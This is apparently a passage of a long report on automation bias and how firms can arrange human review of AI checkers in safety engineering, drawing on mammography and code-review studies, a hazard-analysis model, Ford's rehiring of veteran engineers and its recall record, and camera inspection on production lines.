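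The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One experiment found both patterns using the same design for two tasks. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference across the experiments.

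Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, as an engineer does with "met" or "not met", the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. The combination did better by 0.19 when people created something, though that gain could be due to chance. People may therefore do better drafting a hazard analysis with AI than reviewing its verdicts, provided they can tell which parts of the draft are wrong.

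The strongest result in favour of AI comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists who used the AI program Transpara caught 80.5% of cancers at screening without raising more false alarms, while the usual pairs of radiologists without AI caught 73.8%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be chance. In interim results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do because the program sent most examinations to a single radiologist and only the riskiest to two.

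An earlier eye-tracking study helps reconcile this trial with the experiments on planted errors. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025) reports that Gommers's team found radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged, spent less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Looking mainly where the tool points works well when the tool is usually right. The planted-error experiments measured what happens when the tool is wrong, and made it wrong far more often than a screening clinic would tolerate.

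The steering project shows how a checker can help engineers find more defects even when automation bias makes them miss some. Suppose engineers working alone find 71% of the 40 defects, or about 28. With the checker, they find the 30 it flags and 39% of the other 10, for a total of about 34. If they had searched the passes as carefully as they would have without the checker, they would have found about 37. Automation bias therefore made them miss about three defects, which a supplier would not notice by comparing only 28 with 34.

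People can also trust a tool too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, two radiologists and Lunit's software independently read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. One radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Yet DOTmed reported that radiologists called back only 4.6% of the women whom the software alone had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by just one radiologist. An engineer who has opened 60 false alarms may well dismiss a real defect in the same way.

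### Loss of skill

These experiments measure people while they have the tool, but people may also get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced image-recognition software for finding growths in the bowel. It covered only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

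A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if lack of practice caused it, but the study can't establish that. Nobody randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without the software, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors also did more examinations overall in the later period, so tiredness could also explain the fall. The study is a good reason to measure engineers' unaided performance periodically, but it doesn't show how quickly an engineer who reads only flagged requirements would lose the ability to find unflagged ones.

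### Engineers and code reviewers

Very few experiments test whether engineers search differently after seeing a tool's verdict. The closest is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2024), in which 29 experienced developers reviewed programs, some starting from a review written by ChatGPT and others from nothing. Those who started from the AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save any time. The mammography studies found the same narrowing of the search, but the developers' work is much closer to checking requirements.

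Other recent work addresses different questions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. Labels showed the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not. The reviewers did not see a tool's verdict on the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, takes its main evidence on automation bias from pathology and its evidence on skill loss from a 1983 paper about industrial control, noting that this applies to code review only by analogy.

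There is theory about how safety analysts review AI output, but hardly any measurement. Siddique argues that an engineer who thinks of a hazard missing from the AI's list will tend to doubt that hazard, much as the mammogram readers may have dismissed unmarked signs. Siddique also estimates that engineers reviewing an AI draft would spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying what it contains and the rest looking for what it omits, but this estimate is a modeling assumption that doesn't come from observing engineers at work.

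These effects probably have the same direction in engineering, since they have appeared in work on X-rays, business problems and code, but their sizes probably differ. The mammogram readers in the Lunit experiment typically took 25 to 34 seconds per case, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, and had only the image to work from. An engineer has minutes and can run a calculation or ask a colleague. But a radiologist looks at the same image whatever the software's output, while an engineer may read a tool's summary instead of the document.

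When the supplier tests its engineers on a mix of sound requirements and defects that the checker missed, it can show the checker's passes to only half of the engineers to measure how the passes affect detection. If the passes lower detection from 71% to 39%, as in the Lunit experiment, about 35 judgements on defects in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. The supplier would need more judgements if each engineer judges several defects, because those judgements aren't independent, or if the effect is smaller.

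## Arranging the human review

Reviewers search less carefully once they have seen that a tool passed an item, so the same hours of reading can find more or fewer defects depending on who looks first. A supplier can arrange the work in four basic ways:

| Arrangement | How the work runs | Main cost | When it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-first | The tool gives verdicts or a draft, and people check them | People overlook what the tool missed | Less severe items, or output that someone can confirm quickly |
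| Separate | People and the tool judge the same items without seeing each other's results, then someone merges them | A full human reading, plus time to settle disagreements | Severe requirements with a yes-or-no verdict |
| Clerical | People do all the judging, and the tool formats documents, fills in templates and looks up cross-references | Little time saved | Work that depends on experience the tool lacks, or a tool nobody has tested |
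| People-first | People finish their own analysis, then the tool reads it and looks for gaps | A full human analysis, plus time to sort the tool's suggestions | Open-ended lists, such as hazard analyses and FMEA tables |

Siddique considers tool-first the usual arrangement. The tool's findings can then replace the reviewer's own instead of adding to them. In the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from one of those reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. The researchers recommend using the tool only after a person has inspected the code.

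*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for having people and AI work separately. In the procedure it tests, a person and an AI system each judge a case, and a second person decides if they disagree. The test used ten existing collections of judgements, including skin cancer diagnoses and assessments of deepfake videos, and recombined answers that people had given without AI. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the advice agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases.

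When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse. Advised people whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time, but the second person sided with them against the AI in only 47% of cases. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains when it was right outweighed the losses when it was wrong. A steering supplier can't rely on the same balance, because the tool's errors include the missed defects that the review is supposed to catch.

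People-first review has a different weakness, because tools are bad at noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure. The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. An engineer who asks a tool for missing hazards should therefore expect a long list to sort through, and shouldn't treat an empty list as proof that the analysis is complete.

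A firm doesn't have to choose one arrangement for a whole project. Siddique, like Tan, would choose separately for each activity.

### Siddique's model

Siddique's model, published in March 2026, puts numbers on the four arrangements. It was written for hazard analysis and calculates what share of a product's real safety issues the finished analysis contains. A person working alone finds 85% of them and the tool alone finds 65%. In tool-first review, four mechanisms reduce what the person can add:

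- Framing: the tool's list sets the terms in which the person thinks. A list for an elder-care robot might cover collisions and broken parts, which draws attention away from how someone with dementia would react to the robot. The person can now think of only 80% of the possible issues.
- Attention: checking the tool's entries takes 70% of the effort and leaves 30% for finding new ones.
- Confidence: people doubt a hazard that the tool didn't list, and keep only 70% of the ones they think of.
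- Time: managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24. This leaves the person with 60% of their normal capability.

Some evidence suggests that time pressure also strengthens the other effects. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants gave AI advice more weight when short of time.

The model multiplies the four factors. Let h be the share of issues a person finds alone, a the share the tool finds, s the combined effect of framing, attention and confidence, and t the effect of lost time. With one reviewer, the share found is

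a + (1 − a)·s·t·h

The first term is what the tool finds, assuming the reviewer keeps all of it. The second is what the reviewer finds among the issues the tool missed. Here s is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, so the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68. The reviewer catches fewer than one in ten of the tool's misses, and the result is 17 percentage points lower than if the reviewer had worked alone with a full schedule.

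For separate work, Siddique assumes three analysts, a 12% share of issues that everybody misses, including the tool, and independence among the other misses. The share of issues found is then 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35, or 88%. The clerical arrangement finds 84%, slightly less than a person alone, because a supposedly clerical task occasionally affects the safety content. In people-first review, the person still finds the full 85%, and the tool then looks for the remaining 15%. The person's analysis narrows the tool's search, reducing its capability to 70% of normal, and the person accepts 70% of its correct suggestions. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 90%.

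Siddique says that the parameters are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages therefore show how the assumptions combine and can't be used as forecasts.

### Testing the model

The comparison also favours separate work, which has three analysts while the baseline has one. By Siddique's formula, three analysts would find 87.8% without the tool and 87.9% with it, so almost all of the advantage comes from the two extra analysts.

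The people-first formula leaves out lost time, although the text says time pressure applies to the person's initial analysis. For separate work, Siddique suggests people keep about 85% of their capability. If the same reduction applies to people-first review, the person finds 72% instead of 85%, and the final result falls from 90% to 81%.

A fairer comparison gives every arrangement one analyst and the same amount of time:

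| Arrangement | Siddique's result | Full capability | Capability cut to 85% | Capability cut to 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| Tool-first | 68% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Separate | 88% | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| Clerical | 84% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| People-first | 90% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

The 84% entry for separate work with full capability can't be right. It is lower than what the person finds alone, even though merging the two lists can only add to the person's findings. The formula counts the 12% of issues that everybody misses on top of the 15% that the person misses, when the 12% should be part of the 15%. Siddique also says that tool-first review matches a person alone once the tool finds 74% of the issues, but the formula gives 84%.

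The case against tool-first review depends partly on comparing it with an unhurried person working alone. If the schedule would be cut anyway, a person alone finds 51% and tool-first review finds 68%. With these parameters, tool-first review is better than a person alone whenever that person is working at less than about 81% of their normal capability.

At the 60% level, tool-first review does slightly better than people-first review. This reversal depends on assuming that capability falls in proportion to time, but reviewers usually find the most in the first hours of a search. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If reviewers find 85% of defects in a full schedule, the formula predicts that they find 68% in 60% of the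 time, instead of the 51% that the proportional assumption gives. Applying the formula to both time and attention in Siddique's model puts people-first review at 78% and tool-first review at 71%.

Siddique also assumes a much larger loss of searching ability than the one measured in mammography. Siddique's reviewers keep 17% of their ability to find what the tool missed, before any loss of time. The readers in the Lunit experiment kept 55%, as their detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. With that figure and a full schedule, tool-first review would find 81% of the issues, four percentage points fewer than a person alone. Hazard analysis is more open-ended than searching an image, so the real loss could be larger than in mammography.

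If seeing the tool's output makes people worse at finding its misses, separate work finds at least as much as tool-first review with the same people, tool and hours, whatever the model's other parameters. The experiments on automation bias support that condition. The model doesn't show whether separate or people-first review is better, because that depends on how often people reject the tool's good suggestions. It also leaves out false alarms, which take up much of the reviewers' time in the steering project.

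### A procedure for the steering project

The steering supplier can use separate work for its 200 most severe requirements and tool-first review for the other 1,800. Suppose the checker runs at its more sensitive setting, where it catches 90% of unmet requirements and wrongly flags 15% of met ones. Working alone, engineers catch 71% of unmet requirements and wrongly question 5% of met ones. Reading each requirement takes ten minutes, and settling a disagreement takes 20.

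| Work | Items | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers judge the most severe requirements before seeing the tool's results | 200 | 33 |
| A named third person settles disagreements with the tool | about 38 | 13 |
| Engineers review the tool's flags on the other requirements | 297 | 50 |
| Engineers read a random sample of the tool's other passes | 100 | 17 |
| Engineers judge planted defects mixed in with the real work | 40 | 7 |
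| Total | | 120 |

The supplier should fix these hours before running the tool, since the pressure to cut them will start when the results arrive. If time later runs short, the manager should remove a named piece of work from the plan and reclassify the tool, instead of asking everyone to read faster.

For the 200 severe requirements, the system has to hide the tool's results until each engineer has recorded a verdict and a reason, because simply asking engineers not to look is a weaker safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a written reason whether people agree or disagree with a system, so that agreeing isn't the easier option. One sentence is enough, such as "bench test at minus 40 degrees, 82 milliseconds, limit 100". The engineers judge only whether the design meets the requirement. Checking where numbers like the 80 amperes came from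 is a separate job that the supplier needs done with or without an AI tool.

About 29 of the 38 disagreements will be flags that only the tool raised, and the other nine will be doubts that only the engineer had. The third person should also form a view before learning which verdict came from the tool. Wu and colleagues also used a third engineer to settle disagreements over their answer key.

A simple majority vote would be dangerous here. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, the second person agreed with the AI's wrong answer more than half the time, even when the first person had been right. An engineer who finds a defect that the tool missed could be outvoted in the same way. The third person should therefore need evidence, such as a calculation or a test result, to dismiss a suspected defect, and the requirement should stay open until someone provides that evidence.

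The tool's sensitivity also affects the vote. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that if the machine flags everything, an item passes only when both people pass it. Raising the sensitivity moves the procedure closer to that rule and gives the second person more work. The average number of people per item is 1 plus the chance that the first person and the tool disagree, which is about 1.19 in the steering project. In six datasets of real judgements, the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people.

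For the other 1,800 requirements, engineers review every flag, and they read the sample of passes mainly to look for unfamiliar kinds of defect.

The supplier can use the planted defects to measure how many defects the engineers catch. It can take them from the set it used to test the checker, and should put half among the severe requirements and half among the sampled passes, where the engineer can see that the tool found nothing wrong. If engineers catch 28 of the 40, their true catch rate is probably between about 55% and 82%. Twenty defects in each place are too few to show how much the tool's verdict affects the engineers, so the supplier has to combine several rounds. Someone outside the review must keep a list of the planted defects and make sure that each one stays in a copy and never reaches the real design files. The measured rate may be somewhat too high, because people search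 harder when defects are common.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts by planting errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. The supplier should therefore record both whether the engineer noticed a planted defect and what the engineer did about it.

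### Signs that the review has become a formality

A review can follow this procedure on paper while the engineers merely confirm what the tool reported. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a tool with its measured error rate. If the tool is known to make mistakes and a reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer isn't really checking. In the steering project, the supplier can work out roughly what to expect and look into large departures from it:

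- Near-total agreement. Engineers and the tool should disagree on about 38 of the 200 severe requirements. If they disagree on three, the engineers have probably seen the tool's results first.
- Accepted flags. About nine in ten flags are false alarms, so an engineer who accepts most of them is not checking them. An engineer who rejects all of them is probably not checking either.
- Very short review times. If the plan allows ten minutes per requirement and the median is 90 seconds, the engineers can't be opening the test reports.
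- No findings beyond the tool's. Engineers should raise about nine doubts of their own on the severe requirements. Most will turn out to be unfounded, and a round with no confirmed new defect is normal, but a round with no doubts at all is suspicious.
- Comments only on wording and layout. Yu and colleagues describe how very long assurance cases can drive reviewers to examine the presentation instead of the argument.
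- A falling catch rate on planted defects. This is the most direct sign, because it measures what the review is for.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A median of 90 seconds may be fine for a batch of nearly identical requirements, and long times may mean that someone left the review open during a break. Reviewers who know that managers count objections can also raise trivial ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly recommends that firms combine correction rates with a close look at individual cases. If a number looks wrong, the supplier should ask a colleague to judge ten of the reviewer's recent passes again without seeing the first verdict.

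### The time it costs

Firms buy the tool to avoid reading, but independent review saves no reading on the 200 severe requirements. Engineers read all of them, as they would without the tool, and then spend another 13 hours on disagreements. Reviewing all 2,000 requirements this way would take the supplier about 460 hours, compared with 333 hours for a full reading without the tool.

The time saved comes from the other 1,800 requirements. The whole procedure takes 120 hours, nearly two-thirds less than a full reading. Reviewing only the 330 flags would take 55 hours. An engineer needs 33 hours to read all 200 severe requirements, whether before or after seeing the tool's verdicts, but one who sees the verdicts first probably finds fewer of the defects that the tool missed.

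Tool-first review can also take longer than managers expect. Developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues took an average of 42 minutes without the tool and 56 with it, though the difference could be due to chance. Even a review that listed every planted problem saved no time, because the developers still had to understand and check each comment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which automated review was associated with a longer average time to close a change.

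When a review gets much faster, the supplier needs to know what the engineers stopped doing. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts with nine figures each to check against company filings. When he​ told the reviewer that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. The experiment didn't involve people, but a vendor's exaggerated accuracy claim could plausibly have the same effect on an engineer.

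Lijo proposes dividing the time a shortcut saves by the number of additional defects that escape. This gives the maximum harm per missed defect, in equivalent hours of work, at which the shortcut is still worthwhile. For the severe requirements, reading only the flags would save about 40 hours compared with the full procedure. It would also let through an average of 0.28 more defects, since the tool misses an average of 0.4 of the four unmet requirements in this group and engineers would have found 71% of those. The shortcut is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a missed defect is equivalent to less than about 140 hours of work. If later tests would catch three of every four such defects, the limit for a defect that reaches customers rises to about 570 hours. A steering fault that can kill someone does far more harm than that, but a garbled diagnostic message usually does far less,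 so the supplier can reasonably read only a sample of the tool's passes for requirements of that kind.

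## Experienced engineers and automated quality checks at Ford

Reviewers find only the defects they can recognise, and a company can lose the people who recognise them. In June 2026, Ford executives said that the company had lost such people and had relied too much on AI. This is probably the best-known admission of its kind by a manufacturer, and many news reports have claimed more than the executives said.

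### What the executives said

According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters on 24 June that Ford had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had". Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. In Jacobs' *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, the executives explained that experienced engineers had left and that much of what they knew never reached the data behind the tools, often because nobody had written it down. The 80-ampere limit in the steering project is the same kind of problem. An engineer who remembered heavier cars might question the limit, but a tool given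 only the requirements would not flag it.

The admission is credible because executives have little reason to invent a mistake, but Poon and Galhotra did not name a tool, a part or a defect that a tool had missed. They were announcing a success, since Ford was about to top a quality ranking, and an earlier mistake made the recovery more impressive. Ford's press release the next day did not mention AI (Ford, 2026).

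### What the engineers do now

Ford's release describes the veterans as internal auditors who are free of daily production schedules. They run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for possible failures before the drawings reach the factory. They also train younger engineers and work on the AI tools. Jacobs describes the work on the tools as deciding how Ford collects and interprets the data that goes into them, while news reports call it "reprogramming".

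The most useful part of this arrangement is probably that the veterans don't work to production schedules, because reviewers facing a launch deadline tend to cut back on reading first. Ford has not said whether the veterans can stop a design, or whether they see the AI's results before forming their own view. Both would affect how many problems the reviewers find.

Having the same engineer train a tool and later review its results also has a drawback, because both checks share that engineer's blind spots. An engineer who has only worked on small cars could teach the tool that 80 amperes is a normal limit, then see nothing odd when the tool accepts it. A firm with enough experienced people should have one group train the tool and another review its output.

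Ford has also set up a 40-person software quality team. Jacobs reports that the company added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests, which put the software through unusual conditions. In its release, Ford describes hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios and doesn't call them AI. According to Poon, engineers can rerun all the tests after a late change to "guarantee" that the software works. Rerunning them is good practice and would catch many faults that the change introduced. It can't guarantee that the software works, because a test with the wrong expected result can pass faulty software every time it runs.

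### How many engineers, and where they came from

Ford's release puts the number of engineers at roughly 300, in a passage about vehicle engineering, while TTNews reports 350 over three years. The figures may cover different groups or dates. TTNews says that many of the 350 were former employees and that others came from suppliers. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026) says Ford rehired "some 300", which would mean that all of them had worked there before.

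Ford's description of how it added experienced specialists changed within days. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had "hired" more than 350 of them. A nearly identical statement, which Rosenholtz added on 2 July to *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, says they came "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford has not published how many it rehired, recruited or promoted. The breakdown matters because Ford already employed the engineers it promoted, so in their case it had the knowledge and wasn't using it well.

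Some reports also link the hiring to layoffs. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* has a headline about engineers hired after reported layoffs, and Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) gives a figure for the cuts. IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%* (2026) reports about 5,300 salaried jobs lost since 2020. Ford cut jobs and experienced engineers left, but the executives did not say that Ford had dismissed engineers to replace them with AI.

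### What the quality ranking measures

The ranking that Ford topped comes from the market research firm J.D. Power, which surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees of 2026 models after 90 days and added data on repair visits. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, the best score among mass-market brands, which averaged 177 (JD Power, 2026). Ford's score fell by 41 points from 193 a year earlier, while the industry average fell by 17, from 192 to 175.

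This is a real improvement, but the survey counts any problem owners find, not only safety defects, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's gain. Its ninety-day period is also too short for many safety defects to appear, such as a part that cracks after three winters or a steering controller that overheats when a wheel is pushed against a particular kerb.

Ford improved most in infotainment (the touchscreen, audio and phone connection), the only category in which the industry overall got worse. Better software testing seems a more likely reason for Ford's improvement than hardware design reviews.

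Several other changes could explain the rest. In 2023 Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one manager, and in 2026 it merged that organisation with its digital and design teams. Over a few years it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. It also brought suppliers into development earlier and credits this with 30% fewer problems at product launches. These changes overlapped with the hiring, and Ford has not published a comparison between vehicles the veterans reviewed and vehicles they did not. A more direct measure would be the number of defects the veterans found in designs the tools had already passed. Ford could probably collect this from the minutes of the weekly reviews.

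### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Ford remained the most recalled carmaker in the United States while its ranking rose. The safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes each recall with the number of vehicles affected. *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) gives NHTSA's totals for 2025 and for 2026 up to 24 September. The figures for early May come from Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026).

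| Period | Ford recalls | Vehicles affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 153 | 12,958,128 |
| 2026 to early May | 34 | 9,812,890 |
| 2026 to 24 September | 75 | 14,037,387 |

*Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 2025*, a list built from the government's recall data, also has 153 recalls but about 27,000 fewer vehicles. NHTSA's annual report (2026) gives no total for Ford. It counts 997 recalls of vehicles, equipment, tyres and child seats in 2025, covering 31.3 million items, so Ford accounted for about 15% of the recalls and 41% of the items.

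Ford has issued fewer recalls in 2026, but by September they covered more vehicles than its recalls in all of 2025. A car that Ford recalls twice counts twice, and a few very large recalls dominate the total. The largest, for software that can disable a trailer's brake lights and turn signals, covers 4,381,878 vehicles, nearly a third of the total as of September.

Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator", meaning that they reflect the quality of vehicles Ford designed and built years ago. The model years support this only in part:

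- Hughes (2026), in *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles*, describes a June 2026 recall of vehicles built between 2012 and 2020, whose earlier repairs had failed.
- The trailer recall covers model years 2021 to 2027, according to The News Wheel's *7.4 Million Ford Vehicles Already Recalled in 2026* (2026).
- In October Ford recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators from model years 2025 to 2027. Daily Voice's *Ford Recalls 78K+ Pickup Trucks, Lincoln SUVs* (2026) explains that residue on a touchscreen can make the front passenger seat move by itself.
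- Boston 25 News' *Recall alert* (2026) reports a recall of 30,123 pickups with a tailgate cable that may fail under heavy loads. Ford built them between 31 May and 16 June 2026, just before it announced the ranking.

A fairer test of Galhotra's claim would compare recalls of vehicles at the same age, for example 2026 and 2022 models in their first two years. That comparison won't be possible until 2028.

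Recall counts also depend on how hard a company and its regulator look for defects. NHTSA has supervised Ford more closely since 2024, when Ford paid a penalty for late recalls. A safety advocate in LaReau (2025), *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*, thought that pressure from the regulator partly explained Ford's record number of recalls. NHTSA's figures are consistent with this, since the agency influenced 102 vehicle recalls across the industry in 2025, up from 40 in 2024. AutoGuide's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* reports that about 40 of Ford's 153 recalls involved software fixes that were incomplete or that Ford couldn't verify, so some of the 2025 total reflects earlier repairs that had gone wrong.

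### Whether AI caused any of the recalls

Public records don't show that Ford or NHTSA has traced any recall to an AI tool. A link is possible for newer vehicles but unlikely for the oldest ones, because engineers designed a car built in 2012 long before the recent use of AI that the executives described. Recall reports describe the defective part and the danger, but normally don't name the design check that missed the defect. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that the tools missed no defects.

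The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and classifies it automatically. Its entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* labels the case an AI incident, meaning that an AI system contributed to actual harm. The monitor also classified 11 articles individually, seven as incidents and four as "complementary information", a category for background and responses. Two Bloomberg stories from the same day got different labels.

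None of the 11 explanations links a recall to a specific tool that checked a design. One counts fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, which is part of the car and doesn't check designs. The summary's claim that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI also goes further than what the executives said. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view, and a supplier shouldn't cite this one as proof that AI checking caused recalls.

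### Staffing the reviews

Experience only partly protects people from a tool's mistakes. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled many of the very experienced radiologists too. A firm with experienced reviewers should still have them judge the severe requirements before they see the tool's verdicts.

Most suppliers can't add 350 veteran engineers. Suppose the steering supplier has only two engineers who have worked on heavy cars. Less experienced engineers can review the tool's flags on the less severe requirements, since most of those flags are false alarms. The two veterans are more useful for settling disagreements over the severe requirements, which takes 13 hours, and for asking where each safety-related number came from, which takes a separate 100 hours. During that work, they might remember that 80 amperes was too low.

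The disagreements are also useful for training. A younger engineer can write down a verdict and a reason before hearing the veteran's. If the veteran speaks first, the younger engineer will probably just agree, much as reviewers do with a tool.

### Recording what experienced engineers know

Engineers asked to write down everything they know before they retire usually produce general advice, such as "watch the thermal margins". Questions about particular events work better, for example what has failed on similar products, what happened that made someone choose a certain limit, and what nearly went wrong and why it didn't. The answers then need to go into the requirements, FMEA rows and test cases that later engineers and tools will use.

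A recent Ford recall is a good example, although no public account connects it with an AI tool. The Straits Times' *Ford recalls 704,000 US SUVs for carbon monoxide leaks following two deaths* (2026) reports that the inlet cone of the catalytic converter, part of the exhaust system, can crack and let carbon monoxide into the cabin. By early 2023 Ford had around 170 reports and warranty claims about exhaust smells and noise. Its tests suggested no unreasonable risk, and it closed the investigation after six weeks. In July 2026 it learned that two people had died that January in a parked 2021 Bronco Sport. Ford then ran wider tests and found that the most severe cracks could raise carbon monoxide above its limit. It also found reports suggesting that drivers may keep using a car despite a strong smell or a loud exhaust.

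An engineer who had worked on this case could turn it into four entries. The wording and numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the engineer knows | Where it goes | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cone can crack and let exhaust into the cabin | FMEA row | Effect: carbon monoxide poisoning, highest severity. Do not count the driver noticing a smell as a reliable control, because drivers may carry on. |
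| Why the limit has to hold for a damaged part | Requirement | With the worst crack the cone can develop, carbon monoxide in the cabin shall stay below the company's limit while the parked car idles for two hours with its windows closed. |
| Small cracks can give reassuring results | Test case | Fit a cone with the worst crack found on returned parts, idle the engine for two hours and measure the air at each seat. |
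| Reports of smells came before the deaths | Rule for reopening an investigation | Reopen at 300 reports, or at the first report of dizziness or fainting. |

The last entry records a near miss. Companies lose track of near misses most easily because a closed investigation leaves no change in the design. The threshold for recording one has to be low because a few reports can represent many defective vehicles. Ford estimates that 18% of the recalled vehicles, or about 127,000, have the defect, but it had received reports about only 6,843. If the estimate is right, Ford had received no reports about roughly 95% of the defective vehicles.

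Each entry should also name its source, the vehicles it applies to and the engineer who can explain it. Without those details, someone can copy a sound limit into a project where it doesn't apply, as in the 80-ampere example. An engineer who did not work on the original case should then try applying the entry to a new design. If that engineer has to ask the veteran what "worst crack" means, the entry needs more detail.

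Once the requirement exists, an AI checker can flag a new exhaust design that has no test with a cracked cone. Without the requirement, the checker would have nothing to compare the design with. The supplier can also test the checker on the old failures, provided it keeps some of them out of the material it gives the checker.

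## Automated inspection on the production line

Even when a design is sound, a worker can push a connector only halfway in. To catch mistakes like this, manufacturers photograph each part and use software to check the picture. Ford told Rogelberg that it uses smartphones to check hose and electrical connections, with more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. WardsAuto (2026) reports 17 plants and over 1,000 workstations in North America, so the two counts may cover different things.

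### From a photograph to an alert

Ford's engineers collect images of good and bad connections and train a model on them. According to WardsAuto, the workstation first identifies the vehicle on the line and how Ford is building it. A phone then photographs the connector, and the model on the phone returns a pass or a fail. Software like this usually scores how likely the part is to be good and raises an alert if the score falls below a threshold. When a connector fails, Ford's quality system logs the problem and an operator pushes the connector in. A supervisor at the station, called a process coach, then closes the record and clears the vehicle. Jason Barger, who manages the system at Ford, said that the fix takes one second, but the repair can take several hours if nobody notices the fault until the end of the line.

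Other systems train only on images of good parts and score how much each new image differs from them. This method, called anomaly detection, suits factories that have few images of defects.

A camera can catch a loose connector, a missing clip or the wrong part, but not a design error. If a connector's latch is too weak to hold once the engine bay heats up, every connector on the line will still match the images of good ones. The steering project's controller, with its 80-ampere limit, would also pass. A camera can't see a bent pin inside a closed housing either. If the build record lists the wrong connector for a vehicle, the software will probably accept that connector and flag the right one.

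### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a plant inspects a million connections, of which 200 are loose, and its engineers are choosing between two thresholds:

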